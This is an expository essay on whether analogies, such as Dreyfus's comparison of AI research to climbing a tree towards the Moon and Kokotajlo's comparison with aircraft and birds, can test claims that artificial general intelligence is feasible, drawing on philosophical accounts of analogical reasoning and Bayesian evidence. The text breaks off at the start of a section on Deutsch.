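# Whether analogies can test claims about the feasibility of artificial general intelligence

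## The question, and what it would mean to test an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or only translate documents. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone could build one, and much of the argument relies on analogies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), compared the progress AI researchers claimed to that of a man climbing a tree to reach the Moon. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, compared AI to aircraft, which flew while much about bird flight was still unknown.

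These comparisons are easy to remember, and they point in opposite directions. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests that people use them because nobody has a working theory of general intelligence, and people could learn what to expect and what to do from a likeness to something familiar, such as nuclear fission. The question is whether such a likeness is evidence for or against the claim that AGI is feasible, or only illustrates what the speaker already believed.

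Authors also set different standards for "general". In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Evans quotes, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Evans himself allows that a general intelligence could be no cleverer than a dog. Kokotajlo writes mostly about "transformative AI", a wider category that would include sufficiently powerful research tools. A comparison that works for one of these standards can fail for another.

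### What "feasible" can mean

People who say that AGI is feasible may be making any of three claims:

- AGI is feasible in principle: some artificial system, built by some method, could have general intelligence.
- AGI is feasible by increment: people can reach it by continuing to improve present methods, without a new principle.
- AGI is feasible by a given date: people could build it before, say, 2035.

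If artificial general intelligence can be achieved incrementally, or by a given date, then it is feasible in principle. Feasibility in principle does not imply either of those claims. An early date also does not require the incremental route, since somebody could discover a new principle next year.

The comparison between climbing a tree and reaching the Moon bears only on the incremental claim. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why people could not construct "an artificial embodied agent" out of components sufficiently like those of a human being. He doubted that a digital computer would be enough, and he doubted the methods of his day. Astronauts had already walked on the Moon when his book came out, as he mentions a few pages before the comparison, so the Moon was reachable even though climbing was the wrong method. A reader can therefore accept the comparison and still think AGI is possible.

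The analogy with birds bears most directly on whether artificial general intelligence is feasible in principle. Birds show that something heavier than air can fly, and if intelligence is physical, the human brain shows that a physical thing can have general intelligence. This is encouraging, but an engineer in 1850 could not have learned from birds whether to keep improving the balloon.

Predicting when AGI will arrive requires different evidence, about how much progress is still needed and how fast it is being made. Evans makes this point by comparison with the Apollo programme, whose engineers could use theories of gravity and rocketry to calculate whether a given thrust and fuel load would get a given weight to the Moon. Writing in 2024, he found no equivalent for large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People could see the models improving but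 did not know how far they were from AGI. In the same essay, he says that AGI does not appear to violate any law of physics. The two remarks are consistent because the first concerns the date and the second concerns feasibility in principle. Minsky forecast AGI within three to eight years, and the failure of that forecast is likewise evidence against his timetable but not against the possibility of AGI.

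What counts as "present methods" in the incremental claim also changes over time. In 1972 the phrase covered programs that searched through possibilities using rules of thumb, and by 2024 it covered large language models. A comparison that was fair to the programs of 1972 may be unfair to later ones, so a critic who reuses it has to show that the gap still exists.

### What "different in kind" can mean

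Critics of the incremental claim often say that AGI would be categorically different from current systems. This can mean at least three things, with different consequences.

A claim about feasibility can mean that AGI needs a new principle of operation. Dreyfus gave two possible explanations for the slowdown he saw in AI research. Researchers might have been on a continuum, where each further gain takes more energy, as it does for a body approaching the speed of light. Or they might have faced a discontinuity that called for "not greater effort but entirely different techniques". A rocket differs from a ladder in this way, because lengthening a ladder cannot make it do what a rocket does.

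It can also mean that general intelligence is a capability that appears past a threshold. For example, an aircraft accelerating on a runway stays on the ground until it reaches the speed at which its wings can carry its weight, and then it takes off. The engine and wings work exactly as they did a moment earlier, but the additional speed has abruptly changed what the aircraft can do.

Or it can mean that AGI would be different in nature, a mind rather than a tool. Evans illustrates this intuition well with a database, which has superhuman memory but understands what it is doing no more than a drill understands holes. He also warns that someone who defines AGI as in effect a new life form, with awareness, emotions and rights, and then presumes that it would grow far more intelligent and escape all control, has already assumed that it is dangerous.

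Something can be different in one of these senses and not in the others. An electric lamp works on a different principle from a candle, but nobody thinks it has a different nature. AGI might need a new principle and have no inner life, or it might emerge past a threshold in systems of the present type. Only the need for a new principle directly contradicts the incremental claim. A threshold is compatible with that claim, though it makes dates harder to predict, since progress before the threshold may look like no progress. A critic who argues that present systems have no minds must also argue that AGI requires a mind and that improving these systems could never produce one.

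### The form of the argument

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the basic form of an argument from analogy. With "probably" added to mark that the conclusion is not certain, it runs:

1. Two cases, S and T, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. S also has a feature Q.
3. So T probably has Q as well, or something close to it.

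An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source (S), and draws a conclusion about another case, the target (T). In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued from the Earth (S) to the other planets (T). Like the Earth, the other planets orbit the Sun, take their light from it and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Since the Earth supports life, Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that the other planets did too.

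The tree and aircraft analogies both fit this form. For the critic, the source is the climb and the target is AI research. In both, people get measurably nearer to a distant goal. The climber never reaches it, so AI research carried on in the same way probably never will either. For the defender, the source is the history of flight. In both flight and AI, nature produced the ability first, and engineers set out to produce it by other means, with a poor understanding of the original. Engineers succeeded with flight, so they will probably succeed with AI.

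Since both arguments have the same form, the form cannot settle which of them is any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the schema as a template for all analogical arguments, good and bad, and reports that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for telling which inferences of this kind are valid. The obvious rule, that every shared feature adds some support, fails. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with" among line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, works in both directions, and holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same. The similarity is genuine but has nothing to do with the conclusion, so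 an argument from analogy needs relevant similarity.

### What counts as a test

An observation tests a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

Under Bayes' rule, you multiply the odds you gave the claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio to get the odds you should give it now.

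Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that your neighbour is away on holiday, which is odds of 1 to 4. You then notice several days' newspapers on the doorstep. The chance of seeing them is perhaps 80% if the neighbour is away and perhaps 10% if the neighbour is at home, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds become 8 to 4, and the chance that the neighbour is away rises to about 67%. If the doorstep had been empty, the ratio would have been 20% to 90%, and the chance would have fallen to about 5%. Drawn curtains would be much weaker evidence. If the chance of seeing them is 60% when the house is empty and 50% when it is occupied, the ratio is 1.2, and the chance rises only from 20% to 23%. The door is blue whether or not anyone is at home, so its ratio is 1 and seeing it leaves the chance at 20%.

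Kokotajlo uses this kind of reasoning, without the formula, against a common argument that transformative AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He supposes that a fairly simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough for transformative AI. Evolution, he argues, would still have produced the brain we have, because a brain ten times larger would need too much energy, and because evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient designs even where an engineer could use a crude one. Since the brain would look about the same whether or not such a network would be enough, he counts its complexity as almost no evidence that transformative AI is far off. His claim that the brain would look the same either way is open to dispute, but it is clear what the dispute would be about.

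Comparisons face the same demand, and at first they seem to meet it poorly. Nobody has ever reached the Moon by climbing a tree, and aircraft fly, whether or not large language models lead to AGI. Taken alone, each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1 with respect to AGI. Selection is also a problem. Some projects in history succeeded by steady improvement and others stalled, so a debater who already knows how each turned out can always find one that suits their argument. Finding a fitting comparison is therefore not evidence in itself. For a source case to count as evidence, something has to connect it to the target, such as a common cause or a general pattern that covers both.

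Philosophers often claim only that an analogy makes a hypothesis plausible, which is weaker than claiming that it tests the hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can mean that the hypothesis has gained some degree of probability, or merely that it has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation. Darwin seems to have used analogy in this modest way. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he then checked whether it explained a large number of facts. On this reading, which not all historians share, the analogy helped justify investigating the hypothesis, and Darwin tested it against facts about wild species.

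### Three uses of a comparison

People use comparisons in at least three ways: as evidence for a claim, as a counterexample to an argument, or as a source of hypotheses. Each use has its own standard of success.

The counterexample is the easiest of these to get right. Pima Open's *Module 5*, part of an open logic textbook, explains that a counterexample to a deductive argument is another argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. The procedure is similar for inductive arguments, where the premises only make the conclusion likely, but the content matters more than the form. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) examines the method at length. The method works because the flaw is easy to see in the parallel case.

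Dreyfus first used the tree as a counterexample. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. This is hard to fault as a reply to the definition, but it does not show that AI research was like climbing a tree. Dreyfus went on to say that the field's specific problems needed detailed study, and he qualified his claim of a discontinuity with "perhaps".

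Defenders of AI use flight in the same way. The writer Alexey Guzey parodies a familiar complaint about AI by objecting that every flying machine is incredibly specialised and cannot do most of what birds, the only "general flight" machines, can do. Aircraft are plainly important, so the parody is effective against anyone who infers that AI systems do not matter much because they are narrow. It does not help show that narrow systems become general, since aircraft still cannot do things like perch on a branch.

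A comparison used as evidence has to meet a higher standard, because the source case must make the claim about the target more likely. Kokotajlo calls the history of flight "weak evidence" that transformative AI will arrive once people can train neural networks as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime. One case cannot show that it is typical, and he would like somebody to study other cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had. He thinks flight would be strong evidence if it turned out to be typical of them.

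A loose or even mistaken comparison can still be a useful source of hypotheses. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed he was right. In the nineteenth century some physicists likened atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation of that light, but the comparison had given the physicists something definite to look for.

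Kokotajlo drew a hypothesis of this sort from flight. He guessed that the decisive quantity for early aviation was the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and that powered flight came soon after engines matched the muscles of birds on this measure. He then had an assistant collect figures for historical engines, and they agreed with his guess. But the corresponding guess about AI is that the decisive quantities are the size of a neural network and the length of its training, and testing it requires measuring neural networks, not engines.

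## What makes an analogy relevant

Philosophers since Aristotle, and more recently computer scientists, have tried to say what separates a likeness that supports a conclusion from one that does not. Swans of the same colour and congruent line segments, for example, are alike in a precise logical sense, but this likeness does not help anyone find congruent lines. The simplest way to judge a likeness is to count resemblances, while more careful approaches are based on how the resemblances relate to the conclusion.

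### Counting resemblances

John Stuart Mill held, in *A System of Logic* (1843), that every resemblance between two things makes a further resemblance somewhat more probable, unless you know the first resemblance is irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if two things agree in nine of the ten properties you have compared, the probability that the second shares any other property of the first is 0.9. Mill added that you have to know a good deal about both things. He thought a botanist could infer a lot about a newly discovered plant because people already knew so much botany.

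Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets seems to have failed Mill's condition. Reid knew so little about the planets that a handful of similarities to Earth were a poor guide to the rest. In 1933, the philosopher Susan Stebbing judged the argument more favourably, finding it suggestive because Reid claimed so little. Both judgements fit the standard textbook advice that ignorance weakens an analogy and a modest conclusion strengthens it, but that advice doesn't settle which consideration matters more.

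Mill's proportion also depends on how you count. Orbiting the Sun and taking light from it could count as one resemblance between Earth and Mars or two, and someone who wants a higher score can split them further. Roy Harrod tried in 1956 to strengthen the method by treating the known properties as a random sample, like balls drawn from an urn. But the properties people choose are a biased sample, because advocates of a comparison list similarities and critics list differences.

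A further problem is that no measure of overall similarity, however well it counts similarities, can explain why an analogy supports one conclusion and not another. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) illustrates this with birds. Suppose you examine one red robin and find that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. You can reasonably expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratched beak, even though both conclusions rest on the same similarity, that both birds are red robins. Davies makes the same point about two children who look alike. You might guess one child's shirt size from the other's, but you cannot infer that one is named Skippy because the other is.

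Mill excluded resemblances that you know to be irrelevant, but not those that are irrelevant without your knowing it. Votsis's *Modelling Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of *Ligularia fischeri*, an edible plant, and *Caltha palustris*, a poisonous one that looks very much like it. Mistaking the second for the first poisons several people in Korea every year. Mill's principle allows a forager who does not know whether appearance is related to edibility to treat every shared feature as a reason to eat the second plant.

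In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the first case that the second may or may not share. For Earth and Mars, the positive analogy includes orbiting the Sun, and the negative analogy includes Mars's smaller size. Life belongs to the neutral analogy until someone finds out whether Mars has it.

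Keynes also tried to prove that similarities raise the probability of the conclusion. He assumed that the variety in the universe is limited, so that no object has infinitely many independent groups of qualities. With some further assumptions, he showed that a larger positive analogy makes the conclusion more probable when there is no negative analogy. But the philosopher of science Mary Hesse later pointed out that when there is a non-trivial negative analogy, the probability in Keynes's system does not change. Almost every comparison people argue about includes a real difference, so the proof covers very few of them.

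### The link inside the source

Hesse's own account, published in 1966, sets out an analogy as a table with one column for each case. With Mars as the target, Reid's argument looks like this:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the Sun | orbits the Sun |
| | takes light from the Sun | takes light from the Sun |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
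| | has a moon | has moons |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

Horizontal relations run across a row and are similarities or differences between the two planets. Vertical relations run down a column and connect features of the same planet, such as the light Earth receives from the Sun and the life Earth supports. Mill had looked mainly at horizontal relations, while Hesse required a causal relation within the source column, linking the shared features to the one you want to infer.

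Reid's argument looks weaker once you read down the Earth column. Sunlight plainly helps sustain life, and the planet's rotation helps spread the warmth, but it is much harder to say what the Moon contributes. Life on Earth also depends on liquid water, which is not in the table. Adding more astronomical similarities would not fix that omission.

Hesse also required that the similarities include observable ones and that the known differences not include anything essential to the source. She illustrated the second requirement with the analogy between heat flowing from hot places to cold ones and fluid flowing through a pipe, which strongly influenced the theory of heat conduction. James Joule and others later showed, in the nineteenth century, that heat can turn into work, so heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Hesse concluded that the analogy had become unacceptable, because conservation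 is central to the theory of fluid flow.

Whether a difference between two things is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from comparing them. The discovery that heat is not a substance means that comparing it to a fluid can't show that it is one. But people can still use the comparison to calculate a rate of flow, because the laws of heat flow and fluid flow have the same mathematical form.

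Requiring observable similarities is too strict, since it would exclude analogies between equations, which have been very useful in physics. Requiring a causal link is too loose in some cases and too strict in others. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path, its noise and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment to find out. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve features and this attraction, only a strong correlation, but his argument was still a good one.

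Other analogies rest on a real causal link in the source and still fail. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* describes several from the history of science. Sound travels through air and ripples travel through water, and the medium carries the wave. Nineteenth-century physicists had good evidence that light is a wave, so they inferred that it too had a medium, which they called the ether. They understood the vertical relation between medium and wave well, but it had no counterpart in light, and physicists largely abandoned the ether after Einstein introduced relativity. Understanding a cause in the source is not enough without knowing whether the same cause operates in the target.

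### Shared structure

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that an analogy depends on the relations two cases share, not the simple attributes they share. An attribute describes one thing, such as the Sun being hot, while a relation holds between things, such as the Sun attracting a planet. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system means that the nucleus is heavier than the electron and attracts it, as the Sun is heavier than a planet and attracts it, not that the nucleus is hot.

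Gentner gave most weight to relations between relations. In the solar system, for example, a planet's attraction to the Sun and the difference in their masses together cause the planet to orbit the Sun. This causal relation connects the facts into one system. Gentner called this property systematicity and held that a feature is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a connected system than if it stands alone.

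She and her colleagues built a program, the structure-mapping engine, that applies the idea in three steps. It first finds all the pairs of relations or objects that could match. It then merges them into consistent mappings, such as one that matches the nucleus to the Sun and the electron to a planet. Finally, it scores each mapping for systematicity and picks the best. Given only that the nucleus is heavier than the electron and attracts it, the program infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus because of the mass and the attraction. Votsis notes that physicists reasoned in roughly this way while developing the Rutherford–Bohr model of the atom, which later physics replaced.

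Structure mapping explains why some obvious objections to analogies are irrelevant. The comparison between aircraft and birds is about how wings produce lift, so pointing out that aircraft have no feathers is a poor reply.

A well-structured mapping can still mislead. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Because Antarctica is very cold, it matches present-day Mars more systematically than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. On Gentner's principle, the analogy should therefore support life on Mars today more strongly than life there in the past. This is backwards, because cold makes life harder. The principle gives the wrong result because systematicity does not depend on whether a shared cause helps or hinders the outcome.

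The result also depends on how somebody describes the two cases. A programmer supplies the descriptions that the structure-mapping engine compares, and Votsis objects that a great deal depends on that choice. If you describe both a climb and a research programme as "a series of steps, each of which reduces the distance to a goal", you will get an excellent match because you wrote the similarity into the descriptions.

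Surface features are sometimes the best evidence available. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru. Potters in Peru today put such marks on their pots to pick out their own from a shared kiln, and the archaeologists inferred that the Moche marks had the same purpose. They relied largely on how the marks looked, which would count for little under Gentner's principle.

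### Bartha's two requirements

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts from the vertical relation instead of from the overall likeness. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, restates two requirements from a book he published in 2010:

- **Prior association.** There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature you want to infer.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be no known reason why that connection should fail to carry over to the target.

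The connection can be causal, but it can also be a proof, an explanation, a function or a statistical correlation, so Franklin's argument qualifies.

One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, you might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha advises looking at the proof for rectangles to see what it relies on. Listing ways in which rectangles resemble boxes would not help.

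If a rectangle has sides *a* and *b*, fixing the perimeter fixes the sum *a* + *b*, and the area is the product *ab*. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the best rectangle is a square. The proof relies on this fact about sums and products, and the question is whether a similar fact holds for boxes.

The proof that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter extends to boxes with a given surface area. A box with sides *a*, *b* and *c* has faces with areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. Fixing the surface area fixes the sum of those three areas, and their product is (*abc*)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum, like two, have their largest product when they are equal, so the box with the largest volume has three equal face areas, which makes it a cube. Someone who knew only the rectangle proof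 could not have been sure of this, but would have known exactly what to check.

Bartha also gives the requirements a compact form. Let *P* be the set of known similarities and *N* the set of known differences. Let *F* be the features of the source that contribute to the outcome, and *C* the features that are critical to it. The argument deserves to be taken seriously if

*F* ∩ *P* ≠ ∅ and *C* ∩ *N* = ∅

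An analogy is relevant when at least one contributing feature is among the similarities and no critical feature is among the differences. Votsis illustrates the second condition with a deliberately absurd argument. Diamond and chalk both contain carbon, and diamond scores 10 on the Mohs scale of hardness, so chalk should score 10 too. In fact it scores about 3. Diamond is hard because its carbon atoms bond to one another in a rigid lattice. Chalk has no such lattice, so a critical feature is among the known differences and the argument fails.

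Votsis thinks Bartha accepts correlations too readily. Some are accidental, and Bartha needs a way to tell which ones can support an analogy. Awkwardly, ignorance also makes the second requirement easier to meet. Reid knew so little about the surfaces of the planets that he could hardly have known of a critical difference. Mill treated the same ignorance as a reason to reject the argument.

Bartha has a reasonable answer, because he means his requirements to show only that a hypothesis is worth investigating. Reid's argument may well meet that standard, since sunlight does contribute to life and in 1785 nobody could rule out the rest. But meeting such a low standard would only justify investigating further, for example by building a telescope, and would give little reason to be confident about what the investigation will find.

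### When an analogy becomes a proof

With the right background knowledge, an analogy can sometimes establish its conclusion with certainty. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), the AI researchers Todd Davies and Stuart Russell asked what you would have to know beforehand for this to happen. They wanted a machine to draw conclusions by analogy only when the conclusions were justified.

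Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang of the same design, with the same engine and in the same condition. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is worth about $3,500 too. If John's car is red, nothing follows about the colour of Bob's. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, but the features they share together determine a car's value and not its colour.

Davies and Russell call knowledge of this kind a determination rule. In its simplest form, *P* determines *Q* if either everything with *P* has *Q*, or nothing with *P* has *Q*:

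∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) ∨ ∀x (P(x) → ¬Q(x))

Given this rule, the analogy is a valid deduction:

1. The source S has both *P* and *Q*, so it is false that nothing with *P* has *Q*.
2. By the rule, everything with *P* must therefore have *Q*.
3. The target T has *P*.
4. So T has *Q*.

For example, you may know that either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pay a toll or none do, without knowing which. If you see one car pay, you know that the next one will have to. A more general version covers quantities such as price. If *F* stands for all the determining features and *G* for the result, then any two things with the same *F* have the same *G*:

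∀x ∀y (F(x) = F(y) → G(x) = G(y))

Davies and Russell also require the source to add something that you could not have worked out from the rule and the target. They call this the non-redundancy problem. Aristotle, for example, argued that it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight their neighbours, the Thebans, because the Thebans' war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, had been an evil to them. The argument relies on the rule that it is an evil to fight neighbours, and anyone who already accepts that rule can reach the conclusion without hearing about the Phocians. Likewise, a critic who is already certain that gradual improvement never reaches a distant goal does not need the analogy of the man in the tree.

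A determination rule avoids this because it is weaker than a general law. Bob can know which features determine a car's price without knowing any prices, so he still needs the price of John's car to reach a figure.

The rule also identifies the right source for the analogy. In another example, a computer has to infer what language Jack speaks from the facts that he is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is Italian, male and six feet tall, and speaks Italian. Jill is British, female and five feet ten, and speaks English. Giuseppe shares more features with Jack, so a program that counted resemblances would answer Italian. If the program instead has the rule that nationality determines native language, it ignores height and sex and uses Jill to answer English.

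A set of features can determine a result even if some of them are useless, so determination is a poor definition of relevance. Davies points out that the colour of somebody's shirt technically determines how many steps the Statue of Liberty has, because the number of steps is always the same. He therefore defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to some set that determines the result and would no longer do so without that feature. By this definition, a car's age is relevant to its price, but the shirt's colour is not relevant to the number of steps.

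Most real rules have exceptions. Nationality, for example, does not settle the native language of a Swiss, an Indian or a Canadian. Davies proposes a statistical version, which he calls uniformity, and shows that the method of averaging matters. Suppose you land on an island, see a green bird of an unfamiliar species, and want to know how likely it is that the next bird of that species will be green. You have met ten other species. In nine of them, two birds of the same species match in colour 95% of the time, and in the tenth they match only 20% of the time. Averaging over species gives 87.5%. If the tenth species makes up 90% of the same-species pairs you have seen, averaging over pairs gives 27.5%. Davies prefers the average over species, because you are asking about a new species and not about a bird picked at random from your past. These figures are illustrative, but the same choice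 arises whenever one kind of case supplies most of the examples.

The weakness of the approach is that people seldom have a determination rule when they most want an analogy. When Schaumann guessed that meperidine would relieve pain as morphine does, he had no list of all the properties that settle a drug's effects. Researchers test drugs on animals partly because they lack such a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that stating and defending the rule is at least as hard as defending the original analogy. Davies and Russell accept that they have created a new problem of how anyone acquires the rules, and they suggest deducing a rule from other facts or generalising it from individual cases or narrower rules. Still, their approach shows that an analogy with another technology could prove something about AGI only if somebody had a rule stating which features of a technology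 settle whether gradual improvement will be enough.

### Whether there can be a general rule

Norton thinks the search for general criteria is a mistake. Each new proposal needs more clauses to fit more cases than the last, and at some point the reader still has to judge by intuition. Hesse, for example, requires a causal relation, but philosophers have never agreed on what causation is. Bartha allows several kinds of vertical relation, so Norton thinks Bartha needs a general theory of each kind as well as a theory of analogy.

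Norton instead proposes that every good analogy rests on a particular fact about the two cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. These facts need not share a general form. Anyone who doubts an analogy should investigate the fact it rests on.

Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon shows how this works. In 1610 he watched through his telescope as sunlight advanced across the Moon. Points of light appeared in the dark area ahead of the sunlight, grew, and then joined the bright area. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way, while the plains below are still dark. Galileo concluded that the points were mountain tops and worked out their heights. If the Moon has radius *R*, and a ray that grazes its surface at the edge of the bright area travels a further distance *d* before it strikes a peak, then by Pythagoras's theorem the peak's height is √(*R*² + *d*²) − *R*. He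 put the highest at about four miles, which Norton says compares well with modern figures.

Norton points out that Earth hardly matters to Galileo's argument, even though it looks like a simple analogy between Earth and Moon. Galileo could instead have used a person's head turning in a room lit by a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of it. The argument depends on the changing patterns on the Moon being shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Galileo took a risk in accepting this, because he suspected that a dense vapour covered the Moon and had to assume that it was not bending the light into something like a mirage.

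The Moon also has large depressions that look like seas, but they contain no water. Earth and the Moon are exactly as similar in this argument as in the argument about mountains. The conclusion about mountains is true and the one about seas is false because the same laws of optics hold on both bodies, whereas no law fills every large depression with water.

Engineers treat analogies as Norton recommends. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube, it loses momentum through friction with the walls and also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy is the claim that both losses happen by the same mechanism, and engineers write it as *f*/8 = *St*, where *f* measures the friction and *St* the transfer of heat. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers test the analogy by measuring both sides of the equation, not by tallying similarities and differences.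 The equation fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and it is a rough approximation for turbulent gases.

Bartha agrees that no universal formula exists and says he never claimed to have one. He objects that Norton has described only the easy cases, where somebody already knows the fact that connects source and target. People often use an analogy because they are still looking for such a fact. For example, the three medians of a triangle, which run from each corner to the middle of the opposite side, meet at a single point. A mathematician might reasonably guess that the four corresponding lines in a tetrahedron also meet at a point, before anyone has found the theorem that covers both shapes. Similarly, the physicists who likened atoms to tuning forks had no separate evidence that atoms vibrate that way, since that was what they were proposing. Bartha argues that their analogy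 had no support on Norton's account, yet was worth testing.

Bartha also notes that Norton's facts are less miscellaneous than they seem. Some are generalisations that cover both cases, like the laws of optics, and others, such as the Reynolds analogy, appear to be determination rules. This narrows the dispute but does not refute Norton, because you can know the form of a determination rule without knowing whether a particular one is true.

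Votsis is more hopeful about a universal model, partly because people who want AI to do science need conditions that a machine can apply. He concedes that the existing models face substantial obstacles and proposes another criterion, that the concepts in the argument be relevantly uniform. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a reason to doubt that concepts can be uniform, which is that the things people call games resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, and may share no single feature. Votsis replies that some concepts in natural science are uniform, or at least more uniform than others, and that scientific inquiry tends to make them more so.

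Votsis's criterion is a useful warning, even if one doubts that it will lead to a universal model, because a word such as "progress" or "intelligence" can appear in both columns of Hesse's table and mean different things in each. But the criterion seems better suited to physics, where scientists have spent centuries making their concepts uniform, than to the debate about artificial general intelligence, where people disagree about what intelligence is. On the evidence so far, Norton is right that facts about the particular case decide whether an analogy works, and Bartha is right that people can know in advance which facts to look for.

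### A checklist

Four questions cover most of these authors' criteria for a relevant analogy, and using them doesn't require settling the dispute about universal rules. They apply to a comparison between aircraft and AI as much as to one between planets. A line of British court cases shows how they work. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a ginger beer maker was liable to a woman who fell ill because there was a dead snail in her bottle. Later lawyers had to decide which other cases were like that one.

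1. **What is the vertical relation in the source?** Name the features that led to the outcome, and say how they led to it. The maker could foresee that carelessness would harm somebody, and the drinker had no chance to examine the contents. It made no difference that the product was a drink.
2. **How does anyone know about it?** A proof, a measured law, a reliable correlation and a plausible story give very different amounts of support. In the ginger beer case the judges had published their reasons. If nobody can say why the source turned out as it did, the comparison should go no further.
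3. **Does the target have a counterpart?** Look for evidence in the target itself, and not merely for words that fit both cases. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. A passenger in a lift depends on the repairer's care, and can no more inspect the machinery than a drinker can inspect a sealed bottle.
4. **Which known difference would break it?** Find the feature that the outcome in the source depended on, and check whether the target lacks it. When a defective crane injured a workman, the court refused to apply the principle, because he had been able to examine the crane and already knew about its defects.

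## The case that improving present systems will not lead to AGI

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He expected that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind can. He had some reason for excitement, because he and his colleague Allen Newell had worked on a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. They were also starting on the General Problem Solver, which they hoped would apply the same rules of thumb to many kinds of problem.

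The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that optimism of this sort rested on what he called the first step fallacy, which is treating a limited early success as a good reason to expect the whole project to succeed. Dreyfus, who credited Bar-Hillel with the idea in 2012, observed that anyone who speaks of a first step is already assuming a successful last one. Simon's programs were a first step towards general intelligence only if more steps of the same sort would lead there, which was the point in dispute.

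In 2012, Dreyfus described a man climbing a hill who should not feel assured that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. In *What Computers Can't Do*, forty years earlier, the man was climbing a tree to reach the Moon. People can reach the Moon by means other than climbing, but they can't reach the sky by any means, so the hill better suits the harsher view Dreyfus took in 2012, when he saw no reason to think that AI was possible at all.

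Neither image gives a reason to think that AI researchers are in the climber's position. Dreyfus had offered such a reason in the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that Newell and Simon had shown that computers could solve specific types of problem, but had provided no evidence of insight into intelligence itself. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) traced the field's confidence to its early successes combined with a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that belief is right, understanding a story is just a more complicated version of proving a theorem, and a program that proves theorems is a step towards one that understands stories.

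Dreyfus rejected that belief because he thought digital programs left out three things people do: keep a marginal awareness of what they are not attending to, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that two of them depend on these abilities. He thought progress on the other two types would not bring programmers any closer to these two, which would require "computers of an entirely different sort". He considered the human brain the only existing prototype of such a computer.

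### Deutsch's skyscrapers

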